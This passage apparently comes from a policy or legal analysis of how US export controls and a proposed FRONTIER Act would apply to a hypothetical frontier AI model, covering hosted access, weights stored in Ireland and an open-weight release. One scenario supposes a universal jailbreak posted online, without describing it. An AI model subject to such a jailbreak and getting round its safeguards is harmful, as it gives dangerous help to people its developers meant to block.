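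A 0Y521 entry would probably affect only the weights, because access to a hosted model is probably not an export. In that case, customers in Toronto and Berlin could keep using the model as before. The company would need a licence for the copy in Ireland, and perhaps for foreign engineers in Seattle who handle the weights. Reviewers would start with no presumption against the application, and a company storing its own model in a secure building would have a good chance of approval.

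A full section 4817 rule would arrive too late, since the open-weight model would probably come out first. The agencies would have to consider that model's release and might well decide against a control. If they had already identified this class of model, Commerce could restrict the Irish copy for the five months when a restriction would be most useful.

If BIS required a licence for every model above the classified threshold, the company would face the strictest outcome. It would need a licence for Ireland and, if Commerce again treated access as an export, for every foreign customer. Four weeks of successful safeguard tests would make no difference, because the threshold depends on what the model can do, not on what customers can get from it.

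Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would struggle to find an imminent catastrophic risk in a hosted product whose safeguards work. But the bill allows an order to cover only part of a model's use and to depend on specified security measures. If the Irish data centre were badly protected and the risk of theft were serious enough, the Secretary could restrict the copy of the model held there until the company improved its security.

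The bill is less clear about the open-weight model. It counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", which suggests that a competing model anyone can download would weaken the case for an order. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Ideally, Congress would clarify this before passing the bill, since the question will come up with almost every model.

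Suppose that six weeks after the release, someone posts a universal jailbreak online. The 0Y521 entry would probably not help, because the danger comes from customers' access to the model. Commerce could send a letter that day, and under the FRONTIER Act it could issue a provisional order just as fast. The order would expire, and it would cover American criminals as well as foreign ones, which an export control can do only incidentally. A well-drafted statute can therefore let Commerce act as quickly as it could by letter, so officials who prefer letters need some other reason, such as protecting an intelligence source.

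Commerce could copy much of this procedure without waiting for Congress. It could give each letter an expiry date, attach the CAISI result it relied on, list the conditions for lifting the requirement and name an official outside BIS to hear objections. ECRA neither requires nor forbids these steps. The main reason to put them in a statute is that a later Secretary could otherwise easily drop them.
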